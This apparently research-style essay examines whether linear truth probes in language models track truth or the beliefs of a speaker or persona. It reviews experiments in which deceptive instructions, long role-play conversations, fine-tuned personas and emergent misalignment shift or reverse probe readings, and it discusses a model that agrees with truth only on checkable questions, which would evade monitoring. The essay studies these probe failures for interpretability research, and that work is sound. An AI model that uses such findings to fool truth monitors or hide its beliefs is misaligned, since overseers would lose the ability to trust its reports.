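Instructions can change a truth probe's output even when nobody expresses a new opinion. Ying and colleagues put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before ordinary true and false statements. Since the user had asked for falsehoods, they labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies. Under this labelling, a probe that still tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked what the instruction called for would have an AUROC near 1. Probes fitted to ordinary truths had AUROCs of around 0.55. The instruction seems to have removed most of the separation between true and false statements without cleanly reversing it.

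A probe fitted to the data with the dishonest instruction and tested on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.28, so it ranked the false statement above the true one in roughly 72 of 100 pairs. It had evidently learned something related to truth, but with the sign reversed to suit the instruction. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Long and colleagues, who found that probes track the output a deceptive instruction calls for instead of the facts. In these cases the task changed, so an invariance test that gave such an instruction to only one of two speakers would mostly measure the effect of the instruction.

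Milder wording can also affect probes. Farquhar and colleagues fitted label-free probes to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions. One prompt described a Professor Smith who had instructions to read questions literally and avoid common myths. Another gave the instructions without the professor. On Chinchilla, both prompts made the probes more accurate than a plain prompt did, especially the probes from PCA and k-means. Since the improvement didn't require the professor, a change of task explains it better than a change of speaker. Comparing only the plain and professor prompts would have suggested that the speaker caused the improvement.

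Sentences before a claim can be evidence about it, so a truth feature may rightly respond to them. If a story says that all the shops in town are closed, a truth feature for "The bakery is open" should fall. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting and contradicting sentences, and negated versions of them, before a claim. The probes generally responded to this context, but they often also responded to context that should have made no difference, which is a sign of fragility rather than a response to evidence. The kind of error depended on the layer, the type of model and the data. An invariance test can estimate this fragility by including irrelevant sentences of about the same length as the attributions.

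### Conversations that reverse a probe

The most dramatic movements appear in longer conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers and fitted a probe to tell the factual answer from the other one. Their main measure was the margin

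$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's raw score, $a_i^{+}$ the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the other answer. A negative margin means that the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall.

The researchers began with a prompt that said it was "opposite day" and asked for the reverse of the real answers. A few examples were enough to turn the margin negative on basic science questions. Since the probe might have been tracking which answer was appropriate, the researchers fitted new probes to texts with and without the opposite-day prompt. The new probes kept the right sign under that prompt. The researchers then gave the model two prewritten conversations, one about whether it was conscious and one in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god.

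The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions in both conversations but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed similarly.

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
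| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The reversal appeared in the earliest layers where a probe was reliable, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later ones. Replaying another model's words had much the same effect as letting Gemma write its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal was weaker in the 12B version and nearly absent in the 4B version, so a test on a small model could miss it.

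In the experiment closest to an invariance test, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings swung as the model switched sides. Evidence is a poor explanation for this, because earlier arguments stay in the text when the speaker changes, and a truth feature should still reflect them. A general failure of the probe in long texts is also a poor explanation, because its readings on general facts held steady in the first two conversations. Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model's representations follow the role it is playing rather than a change in its underlying knowledge. In the terms of the invariance test, the probe read a speaker-indexed feature on the disputed topic.

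A change in the task could still explain part of the swing. The answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on whether "you" have subjective experiences, and who "you" refers to may change when the model starts playing a different character. Questions about chakras themselves don't have this problem, so the reversal there is stronger evidence that the feature follows the speaker.

Fiction had far less effect than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, its readings on related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one under test changed them somewhat more. Attributing a belief to a story character may therefore be too weak a change to expose a feature that follows the model's own role, so a test should include versions in which the model itself has argued for the claim.

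The choice of claims matters at least as much. If a change of role reverses a feature on only a few claims, the feature's invariance score will barely rise. The same happens when two speakers agree on most facts. Lampinen and colleagues found that CCS usually beat chance on their questions in an empty context but did worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation. A tester who checked the same candidates mostly on general facts could easily have kept them. Testers should therefore compute the score separately for the claims that the speakers dispute.

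## What truth probes do when the model plays a character

When a text says that Alice thinks bats are blind, the model processes someone else's opinion. A persona is a bigger change because the model itself answers as another person. If the persona comes from further training, the model's weights also change, so a probe fitted before that training may measure something different afterwards.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

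In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues prepared 12 sets of two-option questions and fine-tuned eight small language models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make one kind of mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he calls "13 + 9 = 32" true and "13 + 9 = 22" false. In one set of geography questions, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

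Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to texts with Alice's name and applied them, frozen, to texts with Bob's. On Alice's texts the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe that reads either one fits equally well. On Bob's texts the two often differ. The researchers measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

$$\text{recovered gap} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

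The ceiling comes from a probe trained on Alice's texts with correct labels, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's texts with Bob's labels, both at the final layer. A value of 0 means the transferred probe predicts the facts no better than a probe for Bob's answers, and a value of 1 means it does as well as a probe both trained and tested on Alice's texts.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. These averaged 0.53 and 0.89, so the method's AUROC was about 0.85. The researchers also fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, which is closer to cases where people can check only easy answers. The best probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap, an AUROC of 0.79. Label-free probes did worse, especially when the search covered everybody's texts.

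| Probe | Texts used to fit it | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.15 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.36 |

CCS and PCA are supposed to have the advantage of being able to use unlabelled questions, but here the extra questions made the results worse. This is probably because Bob's answers are as consistent as Alice's, so a search over both can find more than one consistent feature. The experiments with Alice's stated opinion had a similar outcome. For the invariance test, this suggests searching for candidate features on texts without named speakers, then adding the speakers.

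The label-free probes also did worse when the wording varied. When each question appeared in one of ten or more phrasings, the share that CCS recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 0.67 to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every text with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised the CCS share to 0.52.

In the middle layers, frozen probes mostly kept giving the correct answer on Bob's texts, but in later layers they sometimes switched to the wrong answer that the model was about to output. The late layers still contained the correct answer, because a new probe fitted with correct labels to Bob's texts at the final layer had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. An invariance test could therefore pass a candidate from the middle layers and reject one from the late layers, even though the activations in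 both contain the facts.

Mallen and colleagues also ran the transfer in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers in his own texts and testing them on Alice's. These probes did not simply track the model's output either, which suggests that some record of Bob's mistaken answers persists when the text names Alice. Such a record would be a fixed-believer feature, and it would pass the invariance test.

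Four of the 12 question sets ask "Does Bob think that...", so the correct answer is the one that matches Bob's belief, even when that belief is false. A probe that gives the facts on those questions is tracking whether the claim inside the question is true, rather than whether the whole answer is true. The best probe recovered 91 per cent of the gap on the hemisphere questions, which have this form.

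### Why a trained quirk may be easy to see through

The quirky models had learned arithmetic and geography before they were fine-tuned to reproduce Bob's mistakes. The easiest way to learn those mistakes may have been to keep that knowledge intact and change the answer near the end of the computation, which would fit the difference between middle and late layers. Retraining all the weights lowered the average share recovered only from 0.56 to 0.53, so the result probably didn't depend much on the original fine-tuning method, which added only a small correction to the weights.

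Bob's mistakes are also unusually simple. Each quirky model has one rule to apply, and a name in the prompt signals when to apply it. A model that has learned a conspiracy theorist's outlook from thousands of documents has to represent many connected beliefs, and may start doing so in early layers. Mallen and colleagues warn that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural mechanisms, and that representations of the two characters did not have to share the activations with those of many others. They consider it implausible that, in most contexts, an ordinary model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows.

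They also describe a worse case that their models do not cover. A model might always rely on a mechanism that does not track truth but agrees with it on every question people can check. No name in the prompt would then signal a switch to that mechanism, and changing the speaker would have no effect.

### Fifteen historical characters

Historical figures appear in a model's original training text, so their beliefs are a more natural test than Bob's. In June 2026, Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 characters, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they generated 120 statements of several kinds. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin in 1882:

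| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements, which are all false and cover matching topics. A truth feature should be low for both kinds, while a feature for the character's beliefs should be high for the era-believed ones. The design largely avoids the problem of testimony, because telling the model to play a man from 1882 gives it no evidence that the aether exists.

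The researchers used five interventions. The last one does not imitate anybody in particular, and they included it for comparison.

| Intervention | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Prompting | A system prompt with the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge |
| In-context learning | Up to 32 first-person questions and answers with biographical facts, which do not name the character |
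| Persona fine-tuning | Training on 300 answers written in character |
| Character training | Training towards a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then on the character's descriptions of itself |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on bad medical advice |

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. After training on the medical advice, 6 per cent of Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. To test whether the training had also changed how the model represents truth, the researchers scored 13 groups of statements, including denials of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators.

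They placed probe scores on a scale where known false statements average 0 and known true ones average 1. They also tested behaviour by making the model assert a false claim and then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama in the revised version of the paper:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
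|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning the model on a persona made it play the character convincingly but changed the probe's readings little. The model spoke as the character in 98 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Era-believed statements still averaged only 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for era-true ones. When a user challenged the fine-tuned Darwin about the aether, it stayed in character but backed down, saying that it was not a physicist.

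The three shifts do not measure quite the same thing. For persona fine-tuning, the figure is how far era-believed statements rose. For character training, it is the gap between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30. For emergent misalignment, it is how far falsehoods about historical evil rose at layer 56, and some of those are value judgements, such as that Mao was a brilliant visionary. Sturgeon and colleagues add that a probe fitted to plain text carried over to Llama's chat format only in deeper layers, which is a reason to give more weight to layer 56. The order of the three is still plausible, because a separate comparison used the same training recipe and 7,049 examples each for role-play and emergent misalignment. Training Llama to play Ada Lovelace produced a shift of 0.17, while training it on bad medical advice produced one of 0.44.

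The behavioural results also need careful interpretation, because models with emergent misalignment defended false claims at high rates in every group, even simple ones about capital cities. Part of the effect is therefore a general tendency to stick to their answers, but not all of it, since Llama defended misaligned falsehoods 55 per cent of the time and ordinary truths only 35 per cent. More broadly, the post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* points out that current measures of belief cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief.

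### How far the reading moves during role-play

A probe can still classify a claim about the aether as false even when playing a character changes the claim's score. Playing a character lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, but least for statements believed in the character's era. The table shows the average changes at layer 30.

| Kind of statement | Change with prompting | Change with persona fine-tuning |
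|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in every era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.11 |
| Modern facts | −1.73 | −1.18 |
| Era-true | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.07 |

With prompting, the six changes average −1.75. The invariance score excludes this average drop, but era-believed statements fell by 0.84 less than the average, and the score counts that difference as interaction between speaker and claim. With persona fine-tuning, they fell by 1.36 less. Some of the interaction is unrelated to belief. For instance, simple facts fell further than obvious falsehoods, which narrowed the gap between them.

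Sturgeon and colleagues define the protection gap as the difference between the change in score for era-believed statements and the change for era-false statements. At layer 56, the gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for prompting, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for in-context learning. It was positive for all 15 characters under every method except character training, where it was positive for 14. These gaps are in raw score units and are much smaller relative to the distance between true and false. On a scale set by the original model's average scores for era-true and era-false statements, persona fine-tuning produced a gap of only about 0.08 at layer 30.

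This probe is therefore only approximately invariant. Its reading for the aether remains low, but a rule requiring an interaction of exactly zero would still discard it, as would a sensitive enough significance test.

The researchers placed each test statement in the user's turn, so the character heard it rather than said it. They report that the results did not change significantly when the statement came from the model instead. The prompt described Darwin without asserting the test claims, which may be why the readings moved so much less than in Lampinen and colleagues' long conversations, where the model had already argued for the disputed view.

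Control texts help show how much of the gap depends on the particular character. On Llama at layer 30, 32 facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, facts about other characters in the study produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts in the same format produced 0.33 to 0.36. Roughly three-quarters of the gap therefore remained when the facts were about the wrong person, and more than a third remained with the encyclopedia facts. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced a positive gap. These controls serve the same purpose as the placebo table, and they suggest that much of Llama's interaction comes from the change of context rather than from Darwin's or Curie's own opinions.

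If a feature tracks the character's beliefs, its value should also fall on truths the character would reject, such as continental drift. Prompting, in-context learning and persona fine-tuning did not reliably lower it on these truths compared with era-true statements. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the two sets of statements cover different topics. Character training did lower the value on these truths in Llama, and more weakly in Qwen, so it came closer to changing the worldview in both directions.

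### A separate direction for what people once believed

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the protection gap meant that the truth probe partly tracks the character's beliefs. They fitted another linear probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The cosine between the two was −0.003, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical directions.

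The model therefore has information about which falsehoods people once accepted, largely separate from the information the truth probe uses. But this second probe has not been shown to track the speaker's belief. It could succeed by distinguishing respectable old theories from invented errors, without using any information about Darwin. It would then give the aether the same reading whoever was speaking, and would pass the invariance test as a feature for past opinion. To use it as a positive control, a researcher would need to test it on claims that Darwin accepted and Machiavelli rejected, and check that the reading reversed when the character changed.

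Two perpendicular features can still rise and fall together across a set of claims if the model tends to activate them together. To address this for character training, the researchers removed the era-belief direction from the activations and measured the protection gap again. Llama kept 61 per cent of its gap and Qwen kept 78 per cent, so most of the movement was along other directions, although Llama lost a substantial part of its gap.

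### Frozen and retrained probes

Some kinds of training turn the truth direction much more than others. On Llama at layer 56, the cosine between the directions before and after emergent misalignment was about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. The cosine was 0.49 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Persona fine-tuning barely turned the direction, with a cosine of about 0.97 at layer 30.

A frozen probe measures whether the activations for a claim have moved along the old direction. A retrained probe measures where the claim falls between known truths and known falsehoods along the direction that now separates them best. If the retrained probe still gives "false" for the aether, the new model contains a direction that classifies the aether correctly, but it may not be the direction the researcher set out to test.

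The choice can change the result considerably. For character training on Llama at layer 56, Sturgeon and colleagues measured the protection gap in three ways:

| Probe direction | Scale from false to true | Protection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +0.04 |
| Retrained | Recomputed after training | +0.201 |
| Original | Recomputed after training | +0.39 |

The gap is positive each time, but changing the scale alone makes the largest figure about ten times the smallest. This may be because training moved known truths and falsehoods closer together along the old direction, so dividing by the smaller distance magnifies any difference that remains. It would help to report that distance along with the gap.

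Emergent misalignment shows the opposite pattern. For denials of historical atrocities, the shift on Llama was 0.29 with a retrained probe and 0.48 with the frozen one. Because the shift was larger with the frozen probe, it cannot be an artefact of retraining. However, the old direction may not have measured truth as cleanly as before.

In the invariance test, a candidate should pass or fail based on the frozen probe's results, provided that the probe still separates settled truths from falsehoods in the new model. A retrained probe is a useful second measurement. If the frozen probe fails and the retrained one succeeds, training has moved the information, and the researcher has found a new candidate that needs its own test.

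### A truth estimate or the default character's beliefs

Suppose a probe still classifies the claim that the aether exists as false while the model plays Darwin. The model may have an estimate of truth that belongs to no character, or the probe may be tracking the beliefs of the model's default character, a helpful assistant now pretending to be Darwin. Both explanations predict this result, so role-play alone is not enough to distinguish them.

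In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) suggested how something like a truth feature could come from characters. Reliable sources have things in common, such as a formal style and agreement about certain facts. A model that predicts their text could group them into a "truthful persona" and apply what it has learned about the group to new topics. When the researchers fine-tuned an early assistant model, Alpaca, on correct answers to questions about common myths, the share of its answers to unrelated questions that human judges rated truthful rose from 32 to 58 per cent. On another set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

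They also trained a very small model on equations from invented agents. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, and the agents differed in which one they used. When the data included agents that were reliable on all the operators, the model correctly predicted that a new reliable agent would use the true meaning of an operator, even though it had no examples of that agent using it. When no group of agents was reliable on all the operators, the model predicted that the most reliable new agent would use the false meaning, as did the agent it most resembled.

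In this small setup, the model's predictions about truth depended on which agents resembled one another. If a large model's truth feature has the same origin, it will track what reliable sources tend to say, including any mistakes they share. It would also stay fixed when the speaker changes, as long as the model relies on the group's view of the claim and not on the current speaker's reliability. Joshi and colleagues note that their experiments show that some feature groups truthful agents together, but not whether that feature is truth or something that accompanies it.

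In an earlier version of the paper, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fitted one probe to the true answer to each equation and another to the false answer, then tested both on the operator that the new agents had never used. The probes were right 93 and 96 per cent of the time, respectively, for the least reliable agent, and 100 and 79 per cent for the most reliable. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operations were never right more than 48 per cent of the time. The model apparently computed both answers whoever was speaking and chose between them afterwards. Both features would come close to passing the invariance test, even though one of them tracks the false answer.

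Post-training makes one character the model's default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The paper likens the underlying model to an actor or author. On that view, the assistant could keep its own beliefs while playing Darwin, and a probe might read those instead of Darwin's.

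Whether this differs from reading the model's own estimate depends partly on what the assistant is. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* describes a debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that the model makes Claude, Anthropic's assistant, real rather than playing it as a role. Jack Lindsey replied that the same model can also write the user's lines, or John F. Kennedy's, and it seems odd to say that it makes Kennedy real. If Chalmers is right, the assistant's beliefs may be the model's beliefs in ordinary conversation. If the assistant is a role, its beliefs could differ from an estimate the model uses for every character.

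The quirky models are evidence against the simplest version of the default-character explanation. Six of the eight base models were Pythia models, which were trained only to predict text and had no default assistant character, yet probes recovered most of the facts on Bob's texts. The stable feature could still track what a typical writer believes. Under what Mallen and colleagues call the "chameleon" hypothesis, a model keeps one central record, either of truth or of what some typical character believes, and adjusts its output to fit the context.

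Results on emergent misalignment point the other way. After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, its probe readings rose by 0.29 for historical denial and by 0.01 for ordinary facts. Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar rise, of 0.23, after training Qwen 2.5 14B to write insecure code. Bad medical advice might teach a model false medicine, but it contains no evidence about the Holocaust. A change in the model's default character explains the rise for historical denial better than new evidence does, since someone who gives harmful advice may well hold hateful views. Alternatively, the training may have damaged a real truth estimate, or linked it to a general feature for what the model approves of.

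A probe that works consistently across subjects such as chemistry and history may still track the assistant's beliefs rather than truth. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested probes against the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for representations of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation affects what the model does. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately on coherence, and changing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Probes fitted to varied data found directions that worked consistently across subjects, which is a good reason to use varied claims when fitting a probe that will later be frozen. But this uniformity doesn't show that a probe's readings would stay the same when the speaker changes, because the assistant's own beliefs could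 also be uniform across subjects.

A more direct test would give the assistant a belief that the model has been told is false. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes how to do this by training Qwen3-32B on documents stating that "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The trained model acted as though it believed X only when the system prompt called it Qwen3, and the effect was weaker for harmful beliefs. Researchers could apply a frozen truth probe, checked on settled facts, to X with and without that system prompt. If the reading rose only with the prompt, the probe would be following the assistant's beliefs. If it stayed low in both cases while the model's answers changed, that would be evidence that the model has an estimate of truth separate from the assistant's beliefs. No published experiment appears to have combined this training with a truth probe.

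## Why a model of an informed human also stays fixed

Fixed-believer features pass the invariance test because the test changes only the people in the text. Replacing Alice with Tom changes what the speaker believes about bats, but not what Bill Gates or most people believe about them, or what a human would conclude with ample evidence and time.

Let $B(b,c)$ be the model's estimate of how strongly believer $b$ believes claim $c$. For a speaker-indexed feature, the text determines the believer, so the reading is $B(b_s,c)$ and can change with the speaker $s$. For a fixed-believer feature, the reading is $B(b_0,c)$, with the same $b_0$ in every text. The believer may also depend on the claim's subject, such as a doctor for medical claims and an eyewitness for a burglary. The reading still depends only on the claim, so it stays the same whoever is speaking.

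### Why adding speakers does not help

Suppose a feature depends only on the claim, so that $f(c,s) = g(c)$ for every speaker. All the cells in a claim's row then hold the same value, and the row's average is $g(c)$. Every column holds the same list of values, so every column's average equals the mean of the whole table, $\mu$. The claim effect is therefore $g(c) - \mu$, the speaker effect is zero, and the interaction is

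$$\gamma_{cs} = g(c) - \mu - \big(g(c) - \mu\big) - 0 = 0.$$

The invariance score is 0 as long as $g$ differs between claims. This holds for any number of speakers, because each new speaker adds another copy of the same column. If two features $g_1$ and $g_2$ both depend only on the claim, both score 0, and for each claim $c$ the gap between them, $g_1(c) - g_2(c)$, is the same in every column. A tester can find that gap only by choosing a claim on which the two features differ.

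Combining the test with a search for logical consistency does not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues proved that one can reverse a CCS probe's answers on any chosen set of questions without changing its loss, by replacing each probability $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts in the pair. The theorem uses a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. Someone could therefore take a perfect truth probe and reverse it only on the claims an informed human would get wrong. The new probe would have the same loss and invariance score as the original. Like the earlier theorem, this one shows only that such a probe exists.

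A tester can detect some features that track a fixed believer by naming that believer in the text, but only if the tester thinks of the right one. If Gates says in one text that bats are blind and in another that they can see, a feature that tracks his beliefs should reverse between the two. A truth feature should change only as much as his statement counts as evidence, which is not much for a well-known fact. Similarly, wording such as "Most people now think that..." could reveal a feature that tracks popular opinion.

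The test also fails for an idealized informed human, because that person's conclusion is the best evidence of whether a claim is true. Suppose a text reports that someone with all the evidence and unlimited time concluded that a claim is true, and the model treats such a person as right 99.9 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the report then raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.999, and even a probability of 0.01 to 0.91. A feature for truth and a feature for the idealized person's conclusion would both rise, and the tester would learn little from the small difference between them.

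### What the idealization includes

The idealized-informed-human candidate is the model's estimate of how confident a human would be in a claim after four improvements.

| What improves | What the person now has | A mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Everything that people could in principle observe or look up | Thinking that bats are blind because everyone says so |
| Time | No deadline | Guessing the result of a long calculation |
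| Reasoning | No slips in logic or arithmetic | Expecting black at roulette after a run of reds |
| Freedom from bias | No hopes, loyalties or wish to please | Trusting only one's own party's figures |

The person still has human senses, human concepts and a human's place in the world. Without any of the improvements, the candidate would be close to the human simulator in the diamond example. Partial improvements give intermediate features, such as one for expert consensus. These features all depend only on the claim, so they pass the test, even those that model a poorly informed person.

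The definition uses degrees of confidence because a search like CCS might reject a feature for what the person would accept. When the evidence is inconclusive, a careful person accepts neither a claim nor its denial. A feature for acceptance would read 0 for both, which gives the consistency term its maximum value, 1. A feature for confidence can read 0.5 for both, which satisfies the consistency condition and adds only 0.25 to the loss, through the confidence term. If the evidence is inconclusive for 5 per cent of the claims, this adds only 0.0125 to the average loss.

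In *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* (2001), the philosopher Crispin Wright uses the same asymmetry to separate truth from justification. The denial of a claim is true exactly when the claim is not true. But a claim can be unjustified without its denial being justified, because on most subjects people can be in a neutral position that supports neither.

### Truth as the outcome of ideal inquiry

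Some philosophers have argued that truth is nothing more than what ideal inquirers would conclude. C. S. Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, described truth as the opinion that all who investigate are fated to agree on in the end. He gave the example of scientists measuring the speed of light by different methods, whose results differ at first but converge as each method improves.

Peirce also considered the objection that this makes reality depend on what people think. He replied that reality must be independent of what any particular people think, but need not be independent of thought in general. The final opinion, he wrote, "does not depend on what you or I or any man thinks". Even if humans accepted a false claim for as long as they existed, a later species that investigated far enough would still reach the true one. Peirce's final opinion is therefore defined so that, like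 truth, it doesn't vary between individual believers. Showing that a feature doesn't vary between believers thus cannot establish whether it tracks truth or an ideal opinion.

Hilary Putnam proposed a related view in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he called truth an idealization of rational acceptability. He compared ideal conditions for judging a claim to a frictionless surface, which nobody can build but physicists can still reason about. Wright (2000) recounts in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* that Putnam later denied that one set of conditions could be ideal for every question. For example, the right conditions for judging whether there is a chair in his study are to be in the study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head, but these would not help with a question about distant stars.

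Putnam's version more plausibly describes something a language model might represent, because a model could estimate what a well-placed witness would say about each claim without imagining one person who knows everything. But the best position for judging a claim depends on the claim, not on who asserts it, so this feature would be just as invariant.

Wright's notion of superassertibility does not require ideal conditions or a final state in which inquiry is complete. A statement is superassertible if some evidence that people could obtain would justify it, and it would stay justified however closely they examined that evidence and however much more they learned. Wright argues that superassertibility could serve as truth in areas where people could recognize every fact. His examples are comedy and, on many views, morality. It makes little sense, for instance, to say that a joke is funny if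 nobody could ever appreciate it. *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist* (Misak, 2026) describes philosophers who combine superassertibility with other accounts of truth, using correspondence with reality for science and coherence with axioms for mathematics.

If Peirce was right about every subject, a truth feature and the idealized-human candidate would estimate the same thing. Their readings could still differ, because a model might compute them in different ways and make different errors. A model's picture of an informed human comes largely from what actual people have written, so it may include shared mistakes that an ideal inquiry would correct.

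### Facts beyond the reach of evidence

The usual objection to these theories is that some facts leave no trace. Hookway's *Truth and Reality* discusses Putnam's criticism of Peirce, using the question of whether Caesar sneezed three times on the day he first crossed to England. On Peirce's view, the answer seems to depend on what evidence turns up in the future, when it should depend on what happened two thousand years ago. By the 1990s, Putnam himself accepted that "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe" may be true even if nobody can ever establish it.

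Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, gives further examples, including an extraterrestrial too far away in space and time for anyone to detect and the exact kind and amount of matter inside a black hole. Peirce had replied to such cases that nobody can be sure that investigation will never settle a given question. A few years before he wrote, hardly anyone would have expected people to learn what distant stars are made of. This is a good reason not to declare a claim undecidable too quickly, but it doesn't show that every fact leaves enough evidence for people to discover it.

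These examples are less useful for sorting features than for criticizing theories of truth. A truth feature is only the model's estimate, and a model trained on human records knows no more about Caesar's sneezes than a historian does. Suppose the model gives a claim a probability $T$. It expects an informed human to find the answer with probability $a$, and otherwise to remain at 0.5. Its estimate of the human's confidence is then

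$$I = aT + \frac{1-a}{2},$$

and the gap between the two features is

$$T - I = (1-a)\left(T - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The gap is zero if the human is certain to find the answer ($a = 1$) or if the model is completely uncertain too ($T = 0.5$). It is large only when the model is confident about something that people could not find out, as in the last row of the earlier four-claim example. This could happen if the model's training data included records that somebody has since destroyed, or if the model controlled a machine and could predict effects that no human instrument would detect.

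Evidence that misleads everyone produces a larger gap, because the human is then confidently wrong. If a fair coin lands heads 65 times in 100 tosses and somebody melts it down before anyone examines it, a person who studies the record may reasonably conclude that it was biased. Edwards (1996) makes a related criticism of Wright in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, arguing that many test procedures can give the wrong answer even under ideal conditions. A more extreme example is a brain kept alive in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. It might go on believing, falsely, that it has a body, however much its evidence improved. Hoffmann considers this example less secure than the others, because it is unclear whether such a brain could have the relevant beliefs at all.

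In these cases too, the features differ only if the model has avoided the deception. The predictor in the diamond example may have avoided it, because it represents the action that would replace the camera's picture.

Another gap could come from claims that require concepts humans cannot form. A more capable system might know that such a claim is true, but an informed human would have no opinion about it. This gap is hard to use in a test because a person has to write the contrast pair. The tester could refer to the fact indirectly, for example with "The system's description of this material is accurate", but could not then check the answer.

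### Truths that finding out would change

Some truths separate the candidates for a purely logical reason, and a model does not need superhuman knowledge to assess them. The best-known argument appeared in a 1963 paper by the logician Frederic Fitch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces it to a referee's report that Alonzo Church wrote in 1945. It runs as follows:

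1. Suppose that every truth is knowable, meaning that somebody could know it at some time.
2. Suppose also that there is some truth $p$ that nobody ever knows.
3. Then "$p$, and nobody ever knows that $p$" is also a truth, so by step 1 somebody could know it.
4. Anyone who knew it would know each half. They would know $p$, and they would know that nobody ever knows $p$.
5. Only truths can be known, so nobody would know $p$, which contradicts the fact that this person does.

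So nobody could know the combined claim, and one of the two suppositions must be false. Anyone who keeps the first must give up the second and accept that people eventually know every truth, which is absurd. This is a problem for Peirce, for Putnam's earlier view, and for anyone else who holds that all truths are knowable. Some philosophers respond by adopting intuitionistic logic, which does not allow the step from "it is not the case that $p$ is unknown" to "$p$ is known". According to the encyclopedia, most consider this response unsatisfying by itself. Weakening the requirement from knowledge to rational belief does not remove the difficulty, because similar paradoxes arise.

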